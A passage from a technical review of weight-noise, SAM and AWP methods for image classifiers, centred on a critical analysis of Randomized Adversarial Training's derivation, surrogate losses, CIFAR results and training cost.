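| Jacobson and colleagues | 0.01 × largest weight in the filter | about 4% |
| *SmoothOut* | set so that the whole noise vector is 0.01 × length of the filter | 1% |

Li and colleagues go further and reduce the noise on filters that have recently had large gradients. This adds almost no computation because training already computes those gradients. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the change raised accuracy from 80.2% to 80.7%. Some methods learn the noise scales instead, mainly for networks that still add noise when making predictions.

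### How much noise, and when

Too much noise prevents training from settling. Li and colleagues proved an upper bound on the average squared length of the gradient during noisy training, and one term in that bound, $2\beta^2\sigma^2 d$, does not shrink however long training lasts. Here $d$ is the number of weights and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move.

They therefore mix a noisy gradient with an ordinary one:

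$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\big[\lambda\,\nabla L_{B_1}(w+u) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla L_{B_2}(w)\big]$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are two batches of images. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the persistent term falls to a quarter, which let them raise $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.015. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 78.1% without noise, 80.2% with plain noise and 81.2% with the mixture. Combining the mixture with the gradient-based scaling gave 81.4%, or 81.1% when both gradients used the same batch, so the additional images explain little of the gain. On CIFAR-10, plain noise did not help at all (96.0% against 96.1% without it).

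In these experiments, $\sigma$ rose gradually during training. Whether that helps seems to depend on the setting. Zhang, Li and Ju found that linear and exponential increases gave no significant improvement over a constant $\sigma$, but they were fine-tuning pretrained networks with mild noise. Jacobson and colleagues found a large benefit when they trained networks from scratch with much stronger noise.

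The previous section gave their results for a ResNet-18 trained without noise on CIFAR-100. They ran the same test on networks trained for 200 epochs with noise, which was drawn once per batch. Each figure is an average over ten noise draws and three trained networks.

| Noise scale in training | No test noise | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 77.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
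| 0.02 | 78.9% | 77.6% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.07 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

At test noise 0.07, training with matching noise raised accuracy from 47.1% to 59.4%, and training with slightly more noise raised it to 61.4%. Noise-free accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.1%. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that it is best to train with more noise than the network will face. The results support this well at 0.07, but at 0.02 the advantage over matching noise is only 0.01 points. They also chose the stopping epoch by accuracy on the noisy test images, which probably makes all the figures a little too high.

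These figures measure resistance to errors in the weights, not to attacks. The networks had no adversarial training. A network that keeps 61.4% accuracy under weight noise could still misclassify nearly every adversarial example.

The recommendation to overshoot has some theory behind it. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average loss on new data of a network with randomly perturbed weights. The version that Jacobson and colleagues derive holds with probability $1-\delta$:

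$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_{\text{test}}}[L_{\text{new}}(w+u)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\sigma_{\text{train}}}[L_{\text{train}}(w+u)] + \sqrt{\frac{\frac{d}{4}\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{d\,\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\Big) + c}{n-1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $c$ collects smaller terms. The proof starts from a known bound with the same noise scale on both sides. If the Hessian trace is positive, more noise means a higher expected loss on new data, so a limit on the loss at a larger $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ also holds at a smaller $\sigma_{\text{test}}$. Raising $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ increases the first term on the right and decreases the second, so the bound can be tightest when training uses more noise than the test.

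The bound gives no useful guarantee for networks of this size and can at best suggest a direction. For 11.2 million weights, 50,000 images and noise as large as a typical weight, the square root comes to about 6, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

An experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, supports that direction more convincingly. With test noise of 0.02, networks trained at the same noise scale classified 99.9% of training images and 63.3% of test images correctly. Networks trained at 0.08 classified only 82.1% of training images correctly but did slightly better on test images, at 64.2%.

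Strong perturbations cause another problem, which Jacobson and colleagues call a flatness-induced vanishing gradient. They found that gradients were smaller with perturbed weights than with unperturbed ones throughout training. They think perturbed training moves quickly into flat regions, where gradients are small, and can stall there before the loss is low. They expect the most damage in the early epochs, when the perturbed gradients are smallest and the learning rate is highest.

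The remedy is to start without noise and increase it:

$$\sigma_t = \sigma_{\max}\,\min(t/T^*,\,1)$$

where $t$ counts updates and $T^*$ is the length of the ramp. (They call this schedule quadratic, because the variance grows with the square of $t$.) The best ramp reached 0.1 after 45,000 of about 78,000 updates, and raised accuracy at test noise 0.07 from 61.4% to about 65%. A ResNet-50 gained 4.5 points, but a wide network called WRN-16-10 gained only one. The researchers attribute the difference to the wide network's naturally smoother loss.

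A rising schedule could suit adversarial training for a different reason. Its loss sharpens only after the best epoch, so noise may matter most late in training. None of these experiments tested this.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Random noise is wasteful in that most directions barely change the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for the most harmful direction instead:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v)$$

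The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly, so SAM approximates the loss near $w$ by $L(w) + g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient. This is largest when $v$ points along the gradient, which gives $v = \rho\,g/\|g\|$. SAM then computes a second gradient at $w+v$, uses it to update $w$, and discards $v$. Some versions, described in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), take several smaller steps uphill and compute a new gradient for each.

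Even with one step, SAM needs two forward and two backward passes per update (*Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization*, 2025), and the second gradient can't be computed until the first is known. Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024), in *SAMPa*, remove this delay by taking the direction of $v$ from the gradient at a nearby point, which a second processor has already computed. This roughly halves the training time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

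Li and colleagues found that to raise the training loss of a trained ResNet-18 by a given amount, random noise had to move the weights about 100 times as far as SAM's perturbation, which uses the gradient.

SAM's perturbation is also specific to the images that produced it. When Li and colleagues computed the perturbation on one batch and the update on another, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.5% to 78.3%, almost the level of ordinary training. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) reports that a single perturbation per batch does not improve on ordinary training unless the batch is small. Splitting the batch and perturbing the weights separately for each part works better, and a separate perturbation for every image works best.

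In ordinary training, plain noise usually does slightly worse than SAM. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Li and colleagues measured 76.6% accuracy without perturbation, 76.8% with noise and 77.2% with SAM. But plain noise needs only one gradient per step, while SAM needs two, and using a second gradient well can reverse the ranking. A mixture of noisy and ordinary gradients reached 77.8%. Noise stability optimisation, which also uses two gradients, beat SAM by 0.6 to 2.0 points on all six datasets that Zhang, Li and Ju tested. On one of the six, Caltech-256, training without perturbation reached 80.0%, compared with 78.1% for noise stability optimisation and 77.0% for SAM, even though it ended at the sharpest minimum.

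*1st-Order Magic* (2024) reports a surprisingly good result for very weak noise. It replaced SAM's direction with a random one of the same length, 0.05, in a WideResNet-28-10 (a large image network). Accuracy was 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and 82.3% on CIFAR-100, against 97.3% and 83.5% for SAM. The paper concludes that a random direction generalises better than ordinary training and is comparable to SAM. This is hard to credit to the noise, because a length of 0.05 spread over about 36 million weights gives a standard deviation of 0.000008 per weight. Li and colleagues also reached almost the same accuracies, 96.9% and 82.5%, with the same architecture and no perturbation, though with different training settings.

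Fixed-length random perturbations can also fail on very simple problems. When Xie and colleagues minimised $\|x\|^2$, SAM converged but a version that used a random direction did not. The gradient at $x+u$ is $2x+2u$, so even at the minimum each step pushes $x$ away. Averaging the gradients at $x+u$ and $x-u$ gives $2x$, so pairing the perturbations would solve this particular problem.

Jacobson and colleagues compared how well networks trained with SAM and with constant random noise tolerate weight errors. At test noise 0.02, the best SAM network reached 79.1% accuracy and the best random-noise network 77.7%. At 0.07, random noise did better, with 61.4% against 53.6% for SAM. Lengthening SAM's perturbation to $\rho = 0.8$ lowered its accuracy at 0.07 to 19.0%, because the vanishing gradients affect SAM more severely than random noise. A ramp raised SAM's best result at 0.07 to 60.2%.

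### Worst-case perturbation in adversarial training

AWP applies the same idea to the robust loss. The algorithm in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* first runs ten PGD steps to build the adversarial examples. It then computes the gradient of the loss on those examples with respect to the weights, and moves the weights uphill by $v$. The perturbation of each layer is limited to a fraction $\gamma$ of the length of that layer's weights:

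$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\|$$

where $l$ labels the layer. Finally, the algorithm computes a new gradient at $w+v$ on the same adversarial examples, updates the weights and subtracts $v$. It can alternate between improving the examples and improving $v$, but one round is the default. In that round $v$ is still zero when the attack runs, so the adversarial examples target the plain network.

For a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best robust accuracy during training from 52.8% to 55.4% under PGD-20. AWP also reduced robust overfitting, so the gap was much larger at the end of training, when robust accuracy was 54.7% with AWP and 44.4% without it. Clean accuracy at the best epoch fell from 85.6% to 82.0%.

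On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, adding AWP to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.1% to 56.2% and clean accuracy from 84.7% to 85.4%. The AutoAttack figures are stronger evidence than the PGD-20 figures for the ResNet-18.

The same paper compares AWP with random weight noise inside adversarial training, using a PreAct ResNet-18 and perturbation sizes $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 2. AWP improved robust accuracy at values between 0.001 and 0.01. Random noise hardly changed robust accuracy up to 0.3 and lowered it from 0.6. To flatten the loss as much as AWP did at 0.005, the noise had to be as large in norm as the weights ($\gamma = 1$). At that size, the network could no longer fit its adversarial training examples well, and the drop in training robustness outweighed the benefit of flatness.

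The AWP experiments are the most direct evidence against plain weight noise as a defence, and they apply to noise of the size that later work uses. With the starting weights assumed above, the fixed $\sigma$ of 0.01 in Jin and colleagues' method corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.17 in layers with 576 inputs per filter and 0.48 in layers with 4,608. Most of that range lies where the AWP experiments found almost no effect. But the experiments covered plain noise in one architecture, so they don't rule out a gain from pairing, mixing or a ramp.

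### Random SAM and the cost of each method

Liu, Mai and colleagues (2022), in *Random Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, combine random and worst-case perturbation. They observed that the gradient can change direction within SAM's search radius, so that a single step from $w$ may miss the worst point. Their method, R-SAM, draws filter-scaled noise $u$, computes the gradient $g$ at $w+u$, and perturbs the weights by

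$$v = \rho\,\frac{u+\lambda g}{\|u+\lambda g\|}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between noise and gradient. A second gradient at $w+v$ updates $w$. R-SAM thus needs two gradients per update, the same as SAM.

On CIFAR-10, R-SAM was more accurate than SAM by 0.1 points for a ResNet-18 and by 0.2 points for both a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet, differences about as large as the variation between runs. The theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues rely on a theorem that Gaussian noise makes the loss smoother, but the theorem applies to the loss averaged over many draws of noise. A single draw only shifts the loss function, which leaves it as rough as before.

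The amount of computation these methods require depends heavily on whether training already includes an attack. The table lists the number of gradient computations per update, each with a forward and a backward pass. The last column assumes ten PGD steps.

| Method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 1 | 11 |
| One noise draw | 1 | 11 |
| $u$ and $-u$, with one shared set of adversarial examples | 2 | 12 |
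| $u$ and $-u$, with a separate attack on each | 2 | 22 |
| SAM, or AWP in adversarial training | 2 | 12 |
| R-SAM, with one set of adversarial examples | 2 | 12 |

In ordinary training, SAM doubles the computation, and random noise is attractive mainly because it avoids this. In adversarial training that already computes eleven gradients per step, a twelfth adds about 9%, close to the 8% of extra training time that *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports for AWP. Saving that gradient is a weak reason to choose random noise over AWP unless its robust accuracy is at least as good.

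## Replacing the noise by Taylor terms: Randomized Adversarial Training

Randomized Adversarial Training, which Jin and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, uses noisy weights only to generate the adversarial examples. Unlike the methods in the previous section, which compute the weight update at perturbed weights, it updates the plain weights $w$ using a loss with extra terms in place of the noise. These terms come from a Taylor expansion of the network's output, but the formulas that the training program minimises resemble weight noise much less than one would expect from the derivation.

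### The objective

Jin and colleagues start from the TRADES objective and average it over the noise:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f_{w+u}(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{w+u}(x)\,\|\,f_{w+u}(x')\big) \Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. Both outputs in the penalty use the same draw of $u$.

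Two changes follow. Jin and colleagues replace KL with a general classification loss $L$, and they remove the noise from the clean loss, on the assumption that it is small enough not to harm clean performance. For given adversarial examples, this leaves

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(f_w(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_u\, L\big(f_{w+u}(x), f_{w+u}(x')\big) \Big]$$

Removing the noise from the clean loss weakens the link to flat minima. Noise penalises the curvature of the loss it is added to, which here is only the consistency penalty. A network could have a very sharp clean loss without any extra penalty, as long as changing the weights moved its clean and adversarial outputs together.

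The stated motivation is that, in adversarial training, the adversarial examples depend on the current weights, which in turn depend on earlier adversarial examples. A poorly trained network can therefore produce misleading examples that make further training worse. Jin and colleagues expect noise to smooth the weight updates and so make the network more robust.

For each batch, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues goes through three steps:

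1. Draw one $u$, with $\sigma = 0.01$ for every weight.
2. Start each $x'$ at the clean image plus a tiny random change (Gaussian, with standard deviation 0.001), then take ten PGD steps that increase the difference between $f_{w+u}(x)$ and $f_{w+u}(x')$.
3. Update $w$ by gradient descent on the loss

$$L(f_w(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,T_0 + \eta\,T_1 + \frac{\eta}{2}\,T_2$$

$T_0$, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the zeroth-, first- and second-order terms of the expansion. In this section, $\eta$ is the weight on the Taylor terms, not the learning rate. The whole batch shares one random draw, so the attack takes no more computation than in TRADES. Training on CIFAR-10 uses about 391 batches, and therefore about 391 draws, per epoch, which Jin and colleagues consider enough variety.

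With $\eta = 0$ the loss is the TRADES loss, although the adversarial examples are still generated against $w+u$. The experiments use ordinary TRADES as the baseline, so the comparisons don't separate the effect of the noisy attack from that of the added terms. To combine the method with AWP, Jin and colleagues apply the random perturbation on top of AWP's worst-case perturbation.

### The three terms

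Jin and colleagues expand the output in the weights, as in the second section, once for $x$ and once for $x'$. Each expansion has a constant, a linear and a quadratic term in $u$, and they pair up the terms of equal order:

$$T_0 = L\big(f_w(x),\, f_w(x')\big)$$

$$T_1 = \mathbb{E}_u\, L\big(\nabla_w f_w(x)\cdot u,\; \nabla_w f_w(x')\cdot u\big)$$

$$T_2 = \mathbb{E}_u\, L\big(u^\top\nabla_w^2 f_w(x)\,u,\; u^\top\nabla_w^2 f_w(x')\,u\big)$$

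Jin and colleagues conclude that the noisy penalty is at most $T_0 + T_1 + \frac{1}{2}T_2$, and minimise this upper bound instead. $T_0$ is the TRADES penalty, which compares the outputs for the clean and the adversarial image. $T_1$ compares how the two outputs respond to a small change in the weights, and $T_2$ compares their curvature with respect to the weights. In their conference slides, they describe the added terms as approximations that bring the first and second orders close together.

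If the loss followed the bound, every term would be multiplied by $1/\lambda = 6$, giving the three terms weights of 6, 6 and 3. Jin and colleagues instead treat $\eta$ as a free parameter, which they set to 0.3 when using $T_1$ alone and 0.2 when using both terms. The first-order term's weight is therefore 20 to 30 times smaller than the bound implies, and the loss would not be an upper bound on the noisy objective even if the inequality were correct.

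### What the first-order term penalises

Squared error makes the meaning of $T_1$ clear. With $L(a,b) = (a-b)^2$ and a single output,

$$T_1 = \mathbb{E}_u\Big[\big((\nabla_w f_w(x) - \nabla_w f_w(x'))\cdot u\big)^2\Big] = \sigma^2\,\big\|\nabla_w f_w(x) - \nabla_w f_w(x')\big\|^2$$

by the same averaging as in the second section.

Noise on an ordinary loss penalizes any strong dependence on the weights, whereas $T_1$ penalizes strong dependence only when it differs between the two images.

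In the final layer of a classifier, the score for class $j$ is $\sum_i W_{ji}a_i$, where the $a_i$ are the features that the earlier layers computed from the image. The gradient of that score with respect to its own row of weights is the feature vector $a$. This layer therefore contributes $\sigma^2\|a - a'\|^2$ to the first-order term for each class, where $a'$ holds the features of the adversarial image. The term penalises shifts in the features caused by the attack, even if the scores stay the same. This is a more direct route to robustness than a general preference for flat minima.

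$T_1$ doesn't help a network with only one linear layer, because the features are the pixels themselves and $\sigma^2\|x-x'\|^2$ doesn't depend on the weights.

### Whether the bound holds

Jin and colleagues derive the upper bound from Jensen's inequality, which they write as

$$L\Big(\sum_i x_i,\, \sum_i y_i\Big) \le \sum_i L(x_i, y_i)$$

By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. This doesn't carry over to sums. Under squared error, if both $x_i$ are 1 and both $y_i$ are 0, the left side is $2^2 = 4$ and the right side is $1 + 1 = 2$. Jin and colleagues appeal to the "local convexity of loss landscape", which is convexity in the weights, but the step depends on how $L$ behaves as a function of the two outputs it compares.

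Some losses do satisfy the inequality for sums, such as the absolute difference $|a-b|$, for which it follows from the triangle inequality. For squared error, the bound holds if the right-hand side is multiplied by the number of terms, here three, but it is then loose.

Averaging over the noise also helps, because it removes some of the cross terms. Let $D(w) = f_w(x) - f_w(x')$ be the difference between the two outputs. Under squared error, the true average is

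$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[D(w+u)^2\big] = D^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla D\|^2 + \sigma^2 D\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 D + O(\sigma^4)$$

The first two terms on the right are $T_0$ and $T_1$. The third is the residual from the second section, now for the difference between two outputs, and the bound has no corresponding term. $T_2$ can't account for the residual, because it squares a quantity that is already second-order in the noise, which makes $T_2$ proportional to $\sigma^4$. If the residual is positive, the bound fails once $\sigma$ is small enough.

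For example, suppose a single weight has $D(w) = 1 + \frac{1}{2}w^2$, with $w=0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The true average is 1.010075, but the supposed upper bound is only 1.00015.

As before, the residual vanishes in a ReLU network without normalisation layers and away from its kinks. It also vanishes in the two-layer example $f_w(x) = w_2w_1x$. With $\delta = x - x'$, the exact average and the bound are

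$$\delta^2\big(w_1^2w_2^2 + \sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2) + \sigma^4\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \delta^2\big(w_1^2w_2^2 + \sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2) + 2\sigma^4\big)$$

so the bound holds and is nearly tight. PreAct ResNets and WideResNets, the main networks in the experiments, do contain normalisation layers, so this justification doesn't cover them.

The experiments use cross-entropy, which causes a different problem. Both cross-entropy and KL satisfy the inequality for sums of positive numbers (for KL this is the log-sum inequality), but the terms of the expansion are not all positive. Class probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their derivatives add up to 0, and some of these derivatives must be negative unless all are zero. Cross-entropy takes logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers.

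One way around this is to turn each term into probabilities before comparing, using the same softmax function as for the scores. $T_1$ is then well defined, but it would reward a network for reacting more strongly to changes in its weights. When the clean and adversarial responses match perfectly, their cross-entropy equals the entropy of the response, which is about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ for very small responses in a ten-class problem and falls as the responses grow. KL would avoid this, because it is zero for matching responses and roughly proportional to their squared difference when the responses are small.

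The bound is best treated as a heuristic. It gives a plausible list of quantities to match, but matching them may not lower the noisy objective.

Jin and colleagues also sketch an argument from information theory, which they call "un-rigorous" and do not claim as a contribution. It starts from a bound on the gap between a network's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. The bound grows with the information that the losses carry about the weights. Clean and adversarial losses together carry the least information when they are completely correlated, so training should bring the network's clean and adversarial outputs closer together. TRADES already does that without noise, so the argument supports a consistency penalty in general but gives no particular reason to add noise to the weights.

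### What the training program minimises

Computing $T_1$ directly would require differentiating the output's weight gradients a second time at each update, for every image and every class, and $T_2$ would need third derivatives. To reduce the computation, Jin and colleagues replace both terms with surrogates in an appendix, and the notes published with their code confirm that the program uses them.

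The first step replaces the squared distance between gradients with row sums. Let $W$ be a layer's weight matrix, in which row $j$ feeds unit $j$, and let $\Delta_{ji}$ be the derivative of $f_w(x) - f_w(x')$ with respect to $W_{ji}$. The squared distance is $\sum_j\sum_i \Delta_{ji}^2$. The appendix uses

$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_i \Delta_{ji}\Big)^2$$

in its place. Positive and negative differences within a row can now cancel. A row with the differences 3 and −3 contributes 18 to the squared distance but nothing to the new expression, so two very different gradients can count as identical.

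The second step replaces the row sums themselves. Write $r_j = \sum_i \Delta_{ji}$. Jin and colleagues reason that if $r_j$ is large, raising output $j$ for the adversarial image will reduce it, and that in the opposite case raising output $j$ for the clean image will do the same for $-r_j$. They therefore minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}L\big(f_w(x'),\, r\big) + \frac{1}{2}L\big(f_w(x),\, -r\big)$$

which uses the row sums as if they were target outputs. The surrogate for $T_2$ has the same form, with a sum over all the second derivatives that involve row $j$ in place of $r_j$. According to the code's notes, the program simplifies this one further. It uses a Hadamard product, which multiplies two matrices entry by entry, instead of a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other.

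Neither surrogate contains $u$ or $\sigma$, so the noise scale of 0.01 affects only the adversarial examples, and $\eta$ alone sets the strength of the added terms. Under squared error, the real first-order term at $\eta = 0.3$ would multiply the squared gradient difference by $\eta\sigma^2 = 0.00003$. Because its surrogate omits $\sigma^2$, $\eta$ is a poor measure of how much weight noise the training approximates.

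It is also doubtful that the surrogate brings the gradients closer together. The vector $r$ has as many entries as the output only if the layer has one unit per class, which points to the final layer. There, the derivative of score $j$ with respect to $W_{ji}$ is the feature $a_i$, so

$$r_j = \sum_i a_i - \sum_i a'_i$$

for every class $j$. All the entries of $r$ are the same number, the difference in total feature activation, and they carry no information about which class the attack favours. (Any other layer of weighted sums would give the same result if the program applied the formula to that layer's own outputs.) The scores are also linear in these weights, so the second derivatives are all zero and the second-order surrogate has no information to work with.

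The reasoning about raising an output also fails here. If a score has weights 1 and −1 on two features, lowering the adversarial image's second feature raises the score. But it also lowers that image's total activation, so $r_j$ rises when it should fall.

The surrogate's effect depends on details that the formula leaves open. If softmax turns $r$ and $-r$ into probabilities, both become uniform, with 10% for each class of CIFAR-10. Minimising the cross-entropy then pulls both outputs towards less confident predictions. This is a form of label smoothing, which replaces the correct label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution. Jin and colleagues list label smoothing among existing ways to enhance adversarial training. Swapping the roles of target and prediction would make the surrogate constant, with no effect on training. Without softmax, one of $r$ and $-r$ is negative unless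 both are zero, and cross-entropy with a negative target has no lower limit.

If $f_w$ stands for probabilities, the row sums do differ between classes, because each derivative includes a factor $p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. But when the clean and adversarial gradients match perfectly, $r$ is zero and its softmax is again uniform. Under squared error, the real first-order term would then be at its minimum and have zero gradient, while the surrogate would keep pushing the outputs towards uniformity.

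The method may still work, but its results are only weak evidence about weight noise, because they come from testing a particular regulariser added to TRADES with a slightly noisy attack.

### Results on WideResNet-34-10

Jin and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, with $1/\lambda = 6$ and the usual attack limit of 8/255. For each network they report the highest robust accuracy that any saved checkpoint reached. These are their main results, for a WideResNet-34-10:

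| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.65% | 53.0% |
| | TRADES + first-order term | 85.51% | 54.0% |
| | TRADES + both terms | 85.98% | 54.2% |
| | AWP | 85.17% | 56.2% |
| | AWP + first-order term | 86.10% | 57.1% |
| | AWP + both terms | 86.12% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.22% | 26.9% |
| | TRADES + first-order term | 63.01% | 28.1% |
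| | TRADES + both terms | 62.93% | 27.9% |
| | AWP | 60.38% | 28.6% |
| | AWP + first-order term | 63.98% | 29.8% |
| | AWP + both terms | 64.71% | 30.2% |

AWP here means AWP added to TRADES. Every row with an added term has higher clean and robust accuracy than its baseline, whereas changing the weight on the TRADES penalty raises one and lowers the other. With both terms, robust accuracy rises by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Clean accuracy rises by about one point on CIFAR-10 and by considerably more on CIFAR-100, where AWP improves from 60.4% to 64.7%.

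Most of the gain in robustness comes from the first-order term. Adding the second-order term changes AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. Jin and colleagues report only that the standard deviation over three runs is below 0.40 points, so the second-order term may contribute nothing.

The CIFAR-100 results are in one respect more convincing than the CIFAR-10 results. Jin and colleagues chose $\eta$ by comparing results on CIFAR-10 and kept the same values for CIFAR-100, so the gains on CIFAR-100 don't come from tuning $\eta$ to that dataset.

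A gain of about one point is similar in size to the differences between the baseline results that research groups report. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) includes new training runs of TRADES and AWP with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, TRADES reached 51.75%, compared with 53.0% in the table above, and AWP reached 55.35%, compared with 56.2%. The paper copies the published figures for Randomized Adversarial Training, so it is not an independent test of the method.

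In 2023 these were strong results for the architecture, though not the best. Jin and colleagues point out that their 57.4% exceeds the 57.2% of an earlier WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network. But RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, lists two methods from 2022 that reached 57.8% and 58.0% with a WideResNet-34-10 and no extra training data. The leaderboard did not include Randomized Adversarial Training as of April 2026. Its top entry had 73.7% robust accuracy, from a far larger network that trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. (The network with 75.28% that the first section mentioned ranks second there, because an attack adapted to its design lowered it to 73.10%.)

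### The choice of η

Jin and colleagues tried five values of $\eta$ with a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their table has no row for TRADES without the added terms, so the first row here is a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES from *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author. Its clean accuracy of 82.89% is the same as that of the TRADES network in another experiment of the 2023 paper, so the two are probably the same network.

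| $\eta$ | First-order term: clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Both terms: clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TRADES) | 82.89% | 53.81% | 48.6% | 82.89% | 53.81% | 48.6% |
| 0.05 | 83.19% | 53.98% | 48.2% | 83.25% | 54.07% | 48.4% |
| 0.1 | 82.86% | 54.29% | 49.3% | 83.47% | 54.42% | 49.7% |
| 0.2 | 83.55% | 54.86% | 48.8% | 84.13% | 54.91% | 50.3% |
| 0.3 | 83.96% | 55.05% | 49.7% | 84.27% | 54.36% | 48.9% |
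| 0.4 | 83.93% | 54.65% | 48.6% | 84.14% | 54.38% | 49.6% |

Clean accuracy rises fairly steadily with $\eta$ and then levels off. PGD-20 accuracy rises by a little over a point and then falls slightly. AutoAttack accuracy varies irregularly. With the first-order term alone, it falls, rises, falls, rises and falls again as $\eta$ increases. Jin and colleagues describe it as sensitive to $\eta$, but a real dependence on the strength of a regulariser would normally be smoother, so chance probably accounts for part of the pattern.

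This matters because the chosen values of $\eta$, 0.3 for the first-order term alone and 0.2 for both terms together, have the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the table. At those values the gains over TRADES are 1.1 and 1.7 points, but averaged over all five values of $\eta$ they are only 0.3 and 0.8 points. The averages are pessimistic because they include values of $\eta$ that may be too small or too large, so the gain from a fresh run would probably fall between the average and the best result.

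### Other networks and attacks

The gain in robustness depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, adding both terms to TRADES raised the AutoAttack accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, from 46.4% to 47.8%. For VGG16, an older network without shortcut connections between layers, it rose only from 44.3% to 44.4%. Clean accuracy rose by 2.1 points for MobileNetV2 and 1.2 for VGG16. The benefit isn't specific to TRADES, since the terms also improved plain adversarial training. With them, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 47.1% to 48.7% under AutoAttack and from 82.4% to 83.6% on clean images.

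The gains in robust accuracy over AWP were smaller when the limit was on the Euclidean length of the change to the image instead of on the change to each pixel. They were 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Clean accuracy again rose more than robust accuracy, with a gain of 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. Across these experiments, clean accuracy improved more consistently than robust accuracy.

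Jin and colleagues also used attacks that don't need the network's gradients. One of these, RayS, uses only the predicted label to search for the direction in which the smallest change flips it. Against RayS, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 56.06% with TRADES to 57.03% with both terms, and the average distance to the decision boundary rose from 0.0412 to 0.0435. A defence that only obscured its gradients would have no advantage against this attack, so the result is modest evidence that the decision boundary moved. But RayS is a weak attack on these networks, since AutoAttack reduces the robust accuracy of TRADES to 48.6%.

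In a transfer test, they generated adversarial examples on a separate, adversarially trained network and applied them to the networks being compared. Adding both terms to AWP raised accuracy on the PGD-20 examples by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on SVHN.

Jin and colleagues compare their ResNet-18 with weight averaging, which reached 49.44% under AutoAttack in earlier work. They quote 50.8% for their own method and refer to their table of $\eta$ values, but the table lists 50.3%. With the table's figure, the advantage over weight averaging is 0.9 points instead of 1.4. Weight averaging adds almost no computation, so it is a demanding baseline for a method like this one.

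### Cost

Jin and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to train a WideResNet-34-10 on a single Nvidia A100 processor.

| Method | Time per epoch | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1,666 seconds | 12,875 MB |
| TRADES + first-order term | 2,161 seconds | 20,629 MB |
| TRADES + both terms | 2,362 seconds | 26,409 MB |

Using both terms increases training time by 42%, from 93 hours to about 131 over 200 epochs, and doubles the memory. The first-order term alone adds 30% to the time and 60% to the memory, and it is the better trade-off because it provides most of the gain in robustness. A formula applied only to the final layer would seem to need less time and memory than this, so the code may apply it beyond that layer.

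AWP is much more efficient than the Taylor terms. It adds about 8% to training time and gains 3.2 points over TRADES in the CIFAR-10 results above, compared with 1.2 for the Taylor terms. The strongest case for Randomized Adversarial Training is therefore as an addition to AWP, where it gains about one more point if the extra time and memory are available. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation as a limitation and aim to reduce complexity in future work.

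### The landscape plots

Jin and colleagues present their method as a way to find flat minima, and support this with three-dimensional plots of the loss. The surfaces look rugged for TRADES and smoother for their method. Jin and colleagues write that the plots cover both input space and weight space, but the captions of both sets describe changes to the input only. Each plot starts from one CIFAR-10 test image. Along one horizontal axis, the image changes in the direction of the sign of a gradient with respect to its pixels. Along the other, every pixel moves up or down at random.

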